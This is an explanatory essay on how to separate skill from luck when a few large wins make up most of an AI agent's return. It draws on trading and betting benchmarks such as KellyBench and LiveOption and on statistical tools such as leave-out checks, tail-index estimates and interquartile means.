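# Telling skill from luck when a few big wins make an AI agent's return

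## When a few wins make the whole return

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions toward a goal with little or no human help along the way. Some agents place bets, trade shares, run small businesses or search for new materials and proofs. Often, most of their attempts earn nothing or lose a little, and a handful earn enough to cover all the rest. Anyone deciding whether to trust such an agent with more money needs to know how much of its record came from good choices and how much from chance.

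The systems covered in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) include 3,505 accounts that users funded with real money, in the cryptocurrency ether. In each account, a large language model (LLM, the kind of model behind chatbots) traded small speculative coins for 21 days. The agents showed no ability to predict which way prices would move. According to the paper, researchers mostly rank trading agents by profit over hours to days. Over so short a time, a few trades can determine the ranking.

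*LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) had eight models trade stock options that expire the same day, over 102 daily sessions. Three models made a small profit on average, but all eight lost money in their median session. The paper attributes the positive averages to a handful of sessions. GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, averaged +0.14% a session with a median of −3.20%. Sports betting produces the same pattern. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had models bet through a football season, and a single win at odds of 10 rescued GPT-5.4's best run.

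### Episodes, runs and seeds

An episode is one self-contained attempt, such as a bet, trade, game or task, that ends in a payoff. A run is an agent's complete pass through an evaluation and consists of many episodes. Grady and colleagues call a whole football season an episode, but treating each bet as an episode and the season as a run works better for judging luck, because each bet has its own payoff and its own element of chance.

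An agent's gross return is everything it gets back, including the stake, and its net return subtracts the stake. A bet of 1 unit that returns 50 gross has therefore earned 49 net. At long odds, subtracting the stake changes little on a winning bet, but over a whole record the losing stakes add up and can determine whether the agent made money.

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, so runs that differ only in the seed show how much chance alone changes the result. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, replayed past stock markets to LLM agents and found that the returns of two runs of the same model with different seeds differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. The gap between the best and the worst model in the 2026 market was 8.7 points. A reader who saw only one run of each model could easily mistake luck for a difference between models.

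Fixing the seed does not remove all the chance either. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software tasks. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the model and the software around it. Scores still varied at temperature 0, which in theory makes a model pick the same words every time. Hardware rounding and the way servers group requests can still change the output slightly, and one changed word early in a task can lead the agent to take different steps from then on.

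A run is one of many that could have happened, so its average return only estimates the agent's true average. A confidence interval puts a range around that estimate. A 95% interval comes from a method whose ranges would contain the true average in 95% of repeated evaluations. The interval describes uncertainty about the average, so it narrows as data accumulate, even though the payoffs themselves stay just as spread out.

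The bootstrap is one way to compute such an interval. From a record of 200 payoffs, we draw 200 at random with replacement, so that some payoffs turn up more than once and others not at all, and average them. We repeat this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages is the interval. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends the bootstrap as a default because it assumes so little about the data. Its weakness, which matters a great deal here, is that resampling cannot produce an outcome missing from the record. In one of the paper's examples, about 5% of an agent's runs go badly wrong, and a sample of ten runs misses that outcome roughly 60% of the time. When that happens, the average is too high and the bootstrap interval is too narrow.

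### Skill needs a stated opponent

An agent's skill is how much its expected payoff exceeds that of a stated no-skill player in the same conditions. The expected payoff is the average over all the ways chance could have gone. Luck is the difference between the agent's actual payoff and its expected payoff, given its decisions.

The no-skill player must be stated because the same return can count as skill against one such player and as a shortfall against another. Wang's agents chose among 56 large American companies. In 2020 an S&P 500 index fund returned 17.2%, while equal holdings in those 56 companies returned 40.1%, because the list consists of firms that stayed large. An agent that made 30% that year would have beaten the index fund but done worse than someone who bought equal amounts of all 56 stocks.

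Zero profit isn't a neutral baseline either, because the bookmakers' odds in KellyBench contain a margin of about 5.3%. A bettor with no insight should expect to lose around 5% of whatever it stakes, so one that breaks even over the long run has some skill. Researchers who test agents on Atari video games set their baselines by convention. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes a scale on which a player that presses buttons at random scores 0 and an average human scores 1.

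### The long-shot agent

Suppose an agent makes 200 bets of 1 unit each, and each bet pays either 50 units gross or nothing. The prices are fair, so an agent without skill wins 2% of the time, because 2% of 50 units equals the 1-unit stake. It can expect four wins, which would make it break even. A skilled agent that finds bets slightly better than their price would win 3% of the time. It could expect six wins and a net return of +50%.

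This agent won seven times. It got back 350 units on 200 staked, a net return of +75%.

If each bet wins with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of exactly k wins in 200 bets is C(200, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(200 − k), where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bets win. Adding up the terms from k = 7 to k = 200 gives the chance of at least seven wins. That chance is about 11% for the no-skill player, with p = 0.02, and about 39% for the skilled agent, with p = 0.03.

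Neither figure is enough to tell whether the agent has skill, because one no-skill player in nine would do this well or better and most skilled agents would not. The agent won exactly seven times, which has a probability of about 14% for a skilled agent and 6% for a no-skill player, so the record favours skill by a factor of about 2.4. If one agent in ten has this kind of skill (an invented figure, but the judgement always depends on some such figure), then out of 1,000 agents, about 14 skilled ones and 53 without skill would finish with exactly seven wins. The record therefore raises the probability of skill from 10% to about 21%, which is some evidence of skill but much less than a +75% return on a leaderboard seems to offer.

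This is because the return depends on very few wins. Each win moves it by 25 percentage points, and an agent with three fewer wins would have broken even. Luck also contributed to the result whether or not the agent has skill. If the agent has no skill, it could expect 200 units back, and the other 150 came from luck. If it wins 3% of its bets in the long run, it could expect 300, so 100 units of its profit came from skill and 50 from luck.

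### Capped and uncapped payoffs

The long-shot agent's wins are rare, but their size is known in advance, and no bet can pay more than 50. A stake in a young company has no known maximum return. It may pay back nothing, twice the money, or several hundred times the money. Averages settle slowly in both cases, for partly different reasons.

When the payoff is capped, the problem is variance. The standard deviation measures how far a payoff typically lies from the average. It is 1 unit for an even-money bet, which pays 2 units or nothing with equal chances, and 50 × √(0.02 × 0.98), or 7 units, for a no-skill player's long-shot bet. The typical error of an average equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of bets, so after 200 bets the even-money bettor's return is uncertain by about 7 percentage points and the long-shot bettor's by about 50, which is as large as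 the skilled agent's entire advantage. The long-shot bettor needs 49 times as many bets, or 9,800, to reduce that uncertainty to 7 points.

Slow, then, but predictable. The only unknown is one number, the win rate, and the formula above gives the probability of every possible record.

Uncapped payoffs often have a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are common enough to dominate sums and averages. Early-stage venture investments are the standard example. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) draws on several collections of thousands of investments each and fits their returns with a power law, a curve on which large payoffs become rarer only gradually as they grow. But most losing investments return close to nothing, which is less than the modest minimum the curve implies, and the curve allows for unlimited returns, which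 no company delivers. The largest multiples in the industry over two decades ranged from 50 to 1,000 times the stake.

The difficulty is that the size of a single win can vary so widely. Suppose an investor has made 200 stakes of 1 unit that have so far paid back 160 units, a net loss of 20%. If the next stake pays 50 times the money, the net return on all 201 rises to about +4%. If it pays 1,000 times, the return is about +477%. The first 200 results give almost no information about which of these to expect, or how often. For some heavy-tailed distributions the variance is infinite, and the square-root rule then fails altogether. Payoffs surely have some upper limit, but it doesn't help with the calculation if nobody can estimate it.

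Such a record also tends to look worse than the agent's true average before the first giant win, because the payoffs that raise the average have not happened yet. After the giant win, it can look much better. The long-shot agent's record swings too, but its owner knows that no single bet will add more than 50 units.

### Both mistakes cost money

Anyone choosing which agents to keep needs a cutoff. The long-shot bets show what happens at each possible cutoff after 200 bets.

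| Deploy the agent if it has at least | No-skill players deployed | Skilled agents discarded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 wins (+25% net) | 37% | 28% |
| 7 wins (+75% net) | 11% | 61% |
| 10 wins (+150% net) | under 1% | 92% |

No bar in this table works well, because a low one lets many lucky agents bet real money with no advantage, and a high one rejects nearly every agent worth having. Only more information about each agent would improve these results.

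Discarding a skilled agent is the easier mistake to overlook, since nobody sees the profits it would have made. Losing streaks are normal even for a skilled agent. One that wins 3% of its bets has about a 22% chance of losing the next 50 in a row, and a 15% chance of ending a full 200 bets at a net loss. After weeks of losses, its owner would find it hard to keep trusting it. Agarwal and colleagues warn of the same mistake in research, where people can abandon a better method early because unfavourable random conditions made it lose to a worse one.

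Institutions with a lot at stake have done no better than the table suggests. *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors* examines 3,400 plan sponsors (pension funds and similar bodies that hire outside firms to invest for them) between 1994 and 2003. The sponsors hired managers whose returns had been well above a benchmark, but those excess returns did not continue after the hiring. When a sponsor replaced a manager, keeping the old one would have produced about the same result. Some of the managers may still have had skill, but the records the sponsors relied on were a poor way to identify it.

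Researchers in three fields faced this problem before anyone had to judge an LLM agent. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and reward, researchers commonly compare methods on three to ten runs, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that a few outlier tasks can dominate the mean score. In fund management, there are thousands of funds, so some will always outperform by luck alone. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, set out to explain why two influential studies with similar data disagreed on whether any manager does better than luck would predict. In private equity, which includes venture capital, Korteweg and Sorensen (2017), in *Skill and luck in private equity performance*, found a lasting gap of 7 to 8 percentage points a year in expected returns between the top and bottom quarters of firms. They also found that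 returns are so noisy that investors have trouble telling which firms are in which quarter.

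## Measuring how much of the return rests on a few episodes

An evaluator who has the payoff of every episode can measure how much an agent's return depends on its best episodes. The measures range from simple sums to an estimate of how heavy the tail of the payoff distribution is. They work best on gross payoffs, because a net total can be near zero or negative, and a share of such a total means little.

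### The share of the best episodes

Sort the payoffs from largest to smallest and call them x₁, x₂ and so on down to xₙ. The share of the best k episodes is then

(x₁ + … + x_k) / (x₁ + … + xₙ).

The share of the total payout that comes from the best episodes is worth reporting for the single best episode, the best five, and the best 1%. For the long-shot agent, these shares are 14%, 71% and 29%; the last covers two of its 200 bets. An even-money bettor would need to win 175 of 200 bets to reach the same +75% return, and its best five bets would account for under 3% of the total payout.

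The long-shot agent's five best wins earned 245 units net, which is 163% of its total profit of 150 units. The share exceeds 100% because the agent's other bets lost 95 units overall.

The same caution applies to a well-known finding about the stock market. *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (Bessembinder, 2018) measured how much more shareholders gained from each American company than they would have earned on one-month Treasury bills, which are loans to the government. By this measure, about 25,300 companies created a net total of nearly $35 trillion between 1926 and 2016. Five companies created 10% of that total, 90 created over half, and the top 1,092 (about 4%) created as much as the entire net total. *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026) extended the data to 2025 and found that the concentration had increased, with 46 companies creating half of $91 trillion.

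In the longer data, 1,082 companies made 100% of the net wealth but about 90% of all the gains. Of the other 96% of companies, 17,197 lost their shareholders $10.67 trillion compared with Treasury bills and 10,802 gained about the same amount, so together they added almost nothing to the net total. A 90% share is still extreme, but a reader comparing two agents should check that both shares are calculated from the same kind of total, either the net return or the sum of all gains.

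When payoffs have no cap, the best episodes' share of the total in a record also tends to be lower than their long-run share. In *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, Taleb and Douady (2014) consider payoffs that follow a pure power law with tail index α, where a smaller α means a heavier tail. For α above 1, the best fraction q of episodes holds q^((α − 1)/α) of the total in the long run, so the best 1% holds 10% when α is 2 and 66% when α is 1.1. But when they simulated records of 1,000 payoffs with α at 1.1, the best 1% held only 41% on average. With 100 million payoffs, the average was still 61%.

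This happens because a giant payoff counts in both the top group and the total. It can push the share towards 100% but never past it, so the high shares in the few records that contain one do not offset the low shares in the rest. The bias shrinks quickly as α rises towards 2. Splitting a record makes the bias worse, so an evaluator who measures each month separately and averages the results will understate the concentration of the whole year.

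Even with capped payoffs, the share of the return that comes from the top few wins depends on the length of the record. If the long-shot agent kept winning at the same rate for 2,000 bets, its best five wins would make up 7% of the total instead of 71%, though its best 1% of bets would still make up 29%.

### Leaving out the best episodes

A more direct check is to delete the best k episodes and compute the return again. With stakes of 1 unit and total payoffs S, the net return without them is

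(S − x₁ − … − x_k) / (n − k) − 1.

The long-shot agent's return over 200 bets falls from +75% to +51% without one of its wins, +26% without two, +1.5% without three and −23% without four. Its profit therefore depends on three bets, and the 1.5% left without them remains only because deleting a bet also deletes its stake.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed a general version of this check for economics. They look for the small set of observations whose removal changes a result the most. For an average, sorting the observations finds that set. For a more complicated analysis, trying every set would take too long. There are about a billion ways to remove four observations from 400, and testing them at one second each would take over 33 years. Their method estimates how much the result would change if each observation counted slightly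 less, then removes the most influential ones together. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one observation out of 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. Other results held after the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data.

An agent can fail this check and still be skilled. Suppose an agent has made 200,000 of the long-shot bets and wins 3% of them. It would have around 6,000 wins and a net return near +50%, which chance could not plausibly explain. Yet deleting about 2,040 of its wins, roughly 1% of its bets, would erase the profit. The percentage of bets that must be deleted stays the same however long the agent plays, because it depends on the size of the advantage and the payoffs. Broderick and colleagues likewise found that this kind of sensitivity does not disappear as data accumulate, and that it can arise even when the statistical model is exactly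 right.

The check is also one-sided. Deleting three of the long-shot agent's losing bets would raise its return only from +75% to +78%, so the procedure removes good luck and leaves the bad luck in. (A trimmed mean, by contrast, usually cuts both ends.)

A small k shows that the result is fragile. One wrongly recorded payout, or one price that the agent could not have obtained, might reverse it. The deleted episodes are the ones to investigate first. Broderick and colleagues advise against discarding such results, but recommend treating them as less likely to hold in somewhat different conditions. That is a serious warning for anyone about to move an agent from a test to a live market.

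### One bet in a football season

KellyBench, the football-betting test from the previous section, is a real example. Grady and colleagues gave each agent £220 to bet on a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season, divided into 120 matchdays. They rescale the £220 to £100,000 in most of their results. On each matchday, an agent saw bookmakers' odds from just before kick-off and could bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It had to place at least one bet, of as little as a penny. The agents had decades of past results and detailed player statistics, could write and run their own prediction programs, and had no internet access.

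Five models played the season five times each. Three of the 25 runs made money, and six lost everything. The last column below shows the leave-out check for whole runs.

| Model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Mean without the best run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | −18.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | −19.4% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | −60.9% |
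| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | −90.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | −92.6% |

The models stay in the same order, but most of the gap between the first two disappears. That gap was not statistically significant to begin with (p = 0.209). Claude had ranked first in an earlier version of the benchmark with three runs per model, according to *AI Can Code, But It Can't Bet*, a news item on the investment platform Webull.

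GPT-5.4's best run peaked at £496 and then lost ten bets in a row. It recovered when an £8.64 bet on Arsenal against Aston Villa, at odds of 10, made a net profit of £77.76. The run finished with about £295, a profit of £75. Subtracting the profit from the Arsenal bet leaves a loss of about 1%.

Simple subtraction probably understates how much the bet mattered. The agent staked 8% of its bankroll, and £8.64 is 8% of £108, so the win would have raised its bankroll from £108 to about £186 and made every later stake larger. If it kept to 8% throughout, the bet's effect can be removed by dividing the final bankroll by the bet's growth factor, 1 + 0.08 × 9 = 1.72, which leaves £172, a loss of 22%. This assumes that the agent would have made the same later choices with less money, which nobody can check. Still, a leave-out test on a compounding bankroll should divide by a bet's growth factor rather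 than subtract its profit.

Compounding also concentrates returns across runs. Bessembinder's simplest case is an investment that rises or falls 20% in each period with equal probability. After two periods, it has a one-quarter chance of being up 44%, a one-half chance of being down 4% and a one-quarter chance of being down 36%. The average return is zero, but the chance of a loss is three in four. Compounding alone can therefore produce a few good runs among many bad ones.

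Other evidence from KellyBench suggests that the winning runs were lucky. On the bets they chose, all five models made forecasts that were less accurate, on average, than the probabilities implied by the odds. KellyBench also scores the quality of strategies on a 52-point scale written with help from experienced bettors, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 26.5% of the points. The models may even have had an unfair advantage, because their training data extended past the end of the season. One GPT-5.4 agent recalled the score of a match it was about to bet on, but still followed its prediction program.

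This doesn't rule out that a particular run found a good method. Grady and colleagues estimated the role of chance for Claude Opus 4.6 by picking one of its five runs at random, drawing daily results from it to make up a new season, and repeating this 50,000 times. About a third of the simulated seasons ended in profit, although the model lost 11% on average. A human specialist gained 5.1% over 39 bets, but the specialist's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of a loss.

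### The largest payoff against the running total

Plotting the largest payoff so far divided by the sum of all payoffs so far, after each episode, can show whether one episode keeps dominating the record as it grows. If the episodes are independent and come from the same distribution, this ratio shrinks towards zero when the distribution has a finite mean. When the mean is infinite, the ratio doesn't converge to zero, because sooner or later another payoff arrives that is comparable to the sum of all earlier ones. The same plot with squared payoffs checks whether the variance is finite.

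The ratio of the long-shot agent's largest payoff to its total payoff is 1 after the first win, then 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/7. It falls with each win because no win is larger than the one before. The venture investor from the previous section got back 160 units from 200 stakes. If the largest payoff was 20 units, the investor's ratio would be 12.5%, and a next payoff of 1,000 units would raise it to 86%.

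That investor's plot would have looked calm for 200 stakes. A sudden jump therefore deserves more weight as a warning than a smooth decline does as reassurance, especially in a short record. Shuffling the episodes and redrawing the plot a few times helps show which of its features come from the size of the payoffs and which from their order, although the final value is the same in every order.

### Estimating the tail index

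The tail index puts a number on how quickly large payoffs become rare. In a power law, the chance that a payoff above some threshold u also exceeds x is (u/x)^α. If α is 1, doubling x halves that chance, and if α is 2, doubling x cuts it to a quarter. The usual estimate of α, the Hill estimator, uses only the k payoffs above the threshold:

α̂ = k / [ln(x₁/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)], with a standard error of about α̂/√k.

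Suppose an agent's four best payoffs are 40, 20, 12 and 8, and the threshold is 5. The ratios to the threshold are 8, 4, 2.4 and 1.6, and their natural logarithms are 2.08, 1.39, 0.88 and 0.47, which add up to 4.81. The estimate is 4/4.81, or 0.83, with a standard error of about 0.42.

Four wins are too few to estimate the tail index α precisely. An index of 0.83 would mean that the average payoff is infinite, but even if the power law is exactly right, the 95% interval for α runs from about 0.23 to 1.82, which includes values that give a finite mean. Removing the win of 40 changes the estimate to 1.10, and keeping all four wins but raising the threshold from 5 to 7 gives 1.15.

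The formula can also mislead because it returns a number even for data that don't follow a power law. With the same threshold of 5, the long-shot agent's seven wins of 50 give an estimate of 0.43 with a standard error of 0.16, which again suggests an infinite mean. But the mean can't be infinite, because no bet can pay more than 50.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman's *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) is the standard guide to avoiding such mistakes. They also use α, but for the tail index plus 1, so readers have to subtract 1 before comparing their values with the estimates here. They suggest at least 50 observations above the threshold for a reliable estimate. In their tests, they needed about 1,000 such observations when they also chose the threshold from the data.

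A common shortcut for spotting a power law is to plot the share of payoffs above each size on logarithmic scales and look for a straight line. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a log-normal distribution (one whose logarithms follow a bell curve) and an exponential distribution, which has a light tail. All three plots looked roughly straight. They recommend fitting the power law, simulating many data sets from the fit, and rejecting it if the real data lie unusually far from the fitted curve. The rival distributions then need testing too.

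They applied this procedure to 24 data sets that researchers had suspected of following power laws, and ruled out a power law for seven. Of the other 17, they found the case for a power law truly convincing only for the frequency of words in English text. They could rule out the log-normal for just one of the 24. The choice of curve matters because two curves that fit the observed payoffs equally well can give very different chances of a payoff larger than any so far. An evaluator who only needs to know that a few wins dominate doesn't have to choose between them.

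### Why most small portfolios miss the winners

*What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* examines 1,808 early-stage investments up to June 2019, using data from AngelList, a platform where investors buy stakes in young companies. Among the investments that gained value, the top 1% returned at least 22 times the money invested, and the best returned over 100 times. The fitted power law has a tail index of about 1.3, which implies a finite mean but an infinite variance, so ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable. AngelList rejected a log-normal distribution because it fit the smaller returns but not those above about ten times the money. That conclusion rests on relatively few investments, and many of the values were unaudited estimates based on companies' latest funding rounds.

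AngelList then compared a broad index, which put the same amount into all 1,808 companies, with portfolios of ten companies picked at random. The index beat 66% of the random portfolios before fees and 74% after fees were subtracted from both. The index earns the average return, which a few giant wins raise well above what a typical portfolio gets. If one investment in 50 produces such a win, 82% of ten-investment portfolios will contain none.

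The article presents this as evidence that a venture fund must rank in the top quarter to beat the market. AngelList earns fees from investments on its platform, so it has a commercial interest in persuading people to invest broadly. Its "managers" were also simulated, with investments picked at random, and real managers might choose better or worse. The same arithmetic applies in public markets. Bessembinder simulated an investor who held one randomly chosen stock each month from 1926 to 2016, and the investor fell behind the market in 96% of the simulations.

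The random portfolios that beat the index matter as much for judging an agent as those that lost to it. About a quarter of AngelList's random pickers beat the index after fees without any skill, and the best of 50,000 typically returned about 19 times the money invested.

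## Choosing the number to judge the agent by

The right number to judge an agent by depends on how someone will use it. An owner who gives the agent a fixed stake for every bet and collects the total needs to know its mean payoff. If the agent reinvests everything it earns, the owner needs to know its growth rate. A mathematician who will run it on a problem until it finds a proof needs to know the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. When a few wins produce most of the return, an agent can score well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

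### Means, medians and hit rates

The mean payoff is the total divided by the number of episodes. Multiplying it by the number of future bets gives their expected total, as long as the stakes and conditions stay the same. The long-shot agent's mean is 1.75 units gross per bet, or 0.75 net, but this figure depends on seven bets out of 200.

The median is the middle payoff when all the payoffs are sorted by size. It describes an ordinary episode, which helps an owner decide whether a bad week is alarming, but it can't show whether the agent makes money. Whoever took the other side of the long-shot agent's bets lost 150 units in total but gained 1 unit on the median bet. An agent that sells insurance against rare disasters has the same kind of record, with an excellent median until a disaster happens.

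A trimmed mean drops the same share of episodes from each end and averages the rest. Whether the long-shot agent appears profitable depends on the size of the trim. Its net return is +28% after a trim of 1% at each end, −22% after a trim of 2%, and −100% after a trim of 3.5%, which removes all seven wins.

The hit rate is the share of episodes that pay more than some threshold. It suits work in which every success is worth about the same, such as a search for materials that pass a laboratory test. It also suits the long-shot bets, where every win pays 50 units, so multiplying the 3.5% hit rate by 50 gives the mean of 1.75. It misleads when wins and losses vary in size. In LiveOption's same-day option trading, Luo and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Flash made money in 47% of its sessions, the highest rate of the eight models, but lost 0.11% a session on average. GPT-OSS-120B made money in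 only 32% of its sessions but gained 0.14% a session on average, because its typical winning session gained 2.2 times as much as its typical losing session lost. An evaluator should fix the threshold before seeing the results, since moving it afterwards can make a chosen agent look better.

### What reinforcement-learning researchers use

Researchers who test game-playing agents have a similar problem, because a few games can dominate an agent's average. Much of their current practice comes from Agarwal and colleagues. The Atari scale sets an average human's score at 1 and has no upper limit. The algorithms DreamerV2 and M-IQN both scored above 50 on *James Bond*. In an average over 55 games, a score of 50 on one game adds 0.9, almost as much as the 1 an agent would average by playing all 55 at human level.

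Many researchers had therefore switched to the median across games. But an agent can score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median, and the median also varies a lot when there are few runs. Agarwal and colleagues showed this variation on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows an agent two to three hours of play on each. They trained five algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see what researchers with only a few runs might have reported. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median from five runs differed from the 100-run median by 0.03, while SPR's entire advantage over a rival was 0.08.

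They recommend several other summaries. Suppose an agent plays each of four games twice and scores 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 50.

| Summary | How to compute it | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | Add the scores and divide by eight | 6.7 |
| Median | Take the midpoint of the two middle scores | 0.5 |
| Interquartile mean (IQM) | Drop the lowest two and the highest two, then average the other four | 0.525 |
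| Optimality gap | Average the shortfall below a target of 1, counting scores above 1 as no shortfall | 0.475 |

If the 50 were a 5, the mean would fall to 1.05 and the other three values would stay the same. The IQM averages the middle half of the scores, whereas the median depends on only one or two, so the IQM varies less from one small set of runs to another. The optimality gap fits cases where performance beyond the target has little value. Evaluators can choose a different target, but they have to justify it.

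A performance profile is a curve that shows the share of runs scoring above each possible value. In the example, half the runs exceed 0.5 and a quarter exceed 1. The median is the score at which the curve passes one half, and if no score is negative, the area under the curve is the mean. With eight runs, one extreme run can change the curve's height at any point by at most an eighth. If one agent's curve lies above another's everywhere, the agents can be ranked without choosing a single summary, but Agarwal and colleagues note that the curves usually cross when a benchmark has many tasks.

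The long-shot agent's profile for gross payoffs per bet is flat at 3.5% from 0 up to 50, where it drops to zero. The area under it is the mean payoff, 0.035 × 50 = 1.75, so the profile keeps the information that the IQM discards. It is worth publishing next to any single number.

The probability of improvement is the chance that agent X beats agent Y on a task picked at random. To calculate it, we compare every run of X with every run of Y on each task, find the fraction of comparisons in which X scores higher, counting a tie as half, and average these fractions over the tasks. The result doesn't depend on the size of the wins, so an agent that beats Y by 1% in every comparison gets the same result as one that doubles Y's score in every comparison.

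That is a serious limitation for long shots. If we compare single bets, a skilled agent that wins 3% of the time has only a 50.5% probability of improvement over a no-skill player who wins 2%, because both usually lose and tie. The probability rises to 74% if we compare whole runs of 200 bets.

### What changed when the comparisons were redone

Agarwal and colleagues applied these summaries to published results and computed intervals with a bootstrap that resamples runs separately within each task. Several claims of progress became doubtful. M-IQN's developers had claimed a better median than an older algorithm, Rainbow, on the full Atari benchmark, but the intervals overlapped heavily. On six robot-control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had reportedly beaten.

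On Procgen, a set of 16 games that tests whether agents cope with unfamiliar levels, several published algorithms had only a 50% to 70% probability of improvement, meaning the chance of beating the method they claimed to improve on. For another algorithm, UCB-DrAC, the probability was 40% to 50%. A figure of 60% can still reflect a real improvement, with large gains on some games and small losses on others, but the original papers had presented their improvements as facts.

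Some rankings remained unclear under the new summaries too. The Atari algorithms ranked differently by median than by IQM, and the optimality gap suggested that some newer algorithms did worse on the games where agents were still below human level.

The IQM and the probability of improvement also disagree in *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026), which tested methods for making an agent explore its surroundings when it gets no reward. Each method was run with 20 seeds per environment and scored on coverage, the fraction of the space that the agent visited, averaged over training. The paper's own method came first on both summaries, but they differ on the older methods. AdaGoal's IQM was 0.787 and DISCOVER's was 0.742, with intervals far apart, yet the probability that an AdaGoal run beat a DISCOVER run in the same environment was 51%, with an interval from 44% to 57%.

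A method can win about half the comparisons and still have a higher average if it wins by more than it loses. Someone who needs high coverage on average would choose AdaGoal, while someone who only needs to beat the other method in a single unknown environment has no reason to prefer either. On a separate measure of how evenly the agent spread its visits, AdaGoal won 60% of the comparisons and also had the higher IQM.

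### Robust averages can delete the skill

The IQM is a sensible default for Atari, but it doesn't work for the long-shot agent's bets. Of the agent's 200 payoffs, 193 are zero. The IQM drops the top 50, which include every win, so it is zero, and so is the median. A no-skill player also scores zero on both. An agent could even win 50 of the 200 bets, earn a net return of +1,150%, and still have an IQM of zero.

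The table compares the long-shot agent's record with typical records of a skilled agent and a no-skill player, who win six and four bets.

| Summary of 200 bets | Long-shot agent (7 wins) | Skilled agent (6 wins) | No-skill player (4 wins) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean net return | +75% | +50% | 0% |
| Median gross payoff | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IQM of gross payoffs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean gross payoff after a 10% trim at each end | 0 | 0 | 0 |
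| Hit rate | 3.5% | 3% | 2% |
| Best gross payoff | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Only the mean and the hit rate differ between the columns, and both depend on a handful of wins. The robust averages are stable because they leave out the evidence about the agent's skill. So an evaluator who wants to know whether this agent can pick long shots has to accept a noisy number and measure how noisy it is. (If the agent states a probability for each bet, scoring those forecasts instead of the payoffs can avoid some of the noise.)

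Trimming works in Atari mostly because the scale is arbitrary. A score of 50 on *James Bond* means that the agent's margin over random play was 50 times a human's. That doesn't make the result 50 times as useful as human-level play on another game, and a different way of scaling the scores would change the number. Scaling caused a similar problem in Procgen, where researchers had divided scores by those of a standard algorithm called PPO, which produced a heavy tail. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend a scale based on each game's estimated minimum and maximum. With money, however, a payoff of 50 units on one bet is worth as much as payoffs of 1 unit on 50 bets, so trimming it removes real income.

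Trimming across tasks is defensible when scores on different tasks aren't comparable in value and the evaluator wants to measure general ability. It is harder to defend when one task matters more than the others, as when an agent earns most of its owner's income in a single market.

Trimming across runs can preserve the difference between skill and luck, because each run's return already includes its wins. With runs of 200 long-shot bets, the IQM across many runs would be about +46% for the skilled agent and −3% for the no-skill player, close to their true means of +50% and 0%. But the runs have to be long enough. With only 50 bets per run, the median run has one win for both players, so both appear to break even, although their true means still differ by 50 points.

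Uncapped payoffs make this harder. If each run is a ten-investment portfolio like those in the previous section, only about 18% of runs contain a giant win, so the IQM, which drops the top quarter of runs, would usually exclude all of them. Trimming across runs suits an owner who can fund only one run and wants to know what will probably happen. An investor who funds hundreds of runs and pools the proceeds needs the mean of all runs, including those with giant wins.

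Even with moderate outliers, the choice of summary statistic can change which model ranks higher. In KellyBench, GPT-5.4 had a slightly better mean return than Claude Opus 4.6, but if we drop each model's best and worst runs, Claude does better, averaging −10.9% to GPT-5.4's −13.6%. Evaluators should choose the statistic before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever one favours the model they like.

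Trimming across single episodes makes sense when the extreme payoffs are errors or when the aim is to learn how the agent handles ordinary cases. It also works as a diagnostic alongside the mean.

### Means beside medians in LiveOption

LiveOption's protocol includes a median and 10% and 20% trimmed means with every mean, so readers can see how much the largest gains contribute. In same-day trading, three models had positive means but negative medians, and each gained more in its best session than over the whole year. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 11.0 percentage points over the year, counting each session's return equally, and 28.8 points in its best session.

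A separate task, trading options around earnings announcements, gave a similar result. All eight models had negative median returns, and only GPT-5.6-Terra had a positive mean return, at +0.40% per case with a median of −0.68%. Across both tasks, Luo and colleagues counted 38 extreme gains and five extreme losses.

Another test hid an agent's own open positions from it. For each of three models, the test compared 24 same-day sessions with and without this information. Without it, average returns rose for all three models, by 2.4 percentage points overall, but the median change was negative for all three. An evaluator would therefore have removed the information if judging only by the mean, but kept it if judging only by the median. None of the changes in average return was statistically significant. However, the average largest fall in the account's value during a session grew from 4.4% to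 12.4% when the positions were hidden, which is a good reason to keep the information whichever average one prefers.

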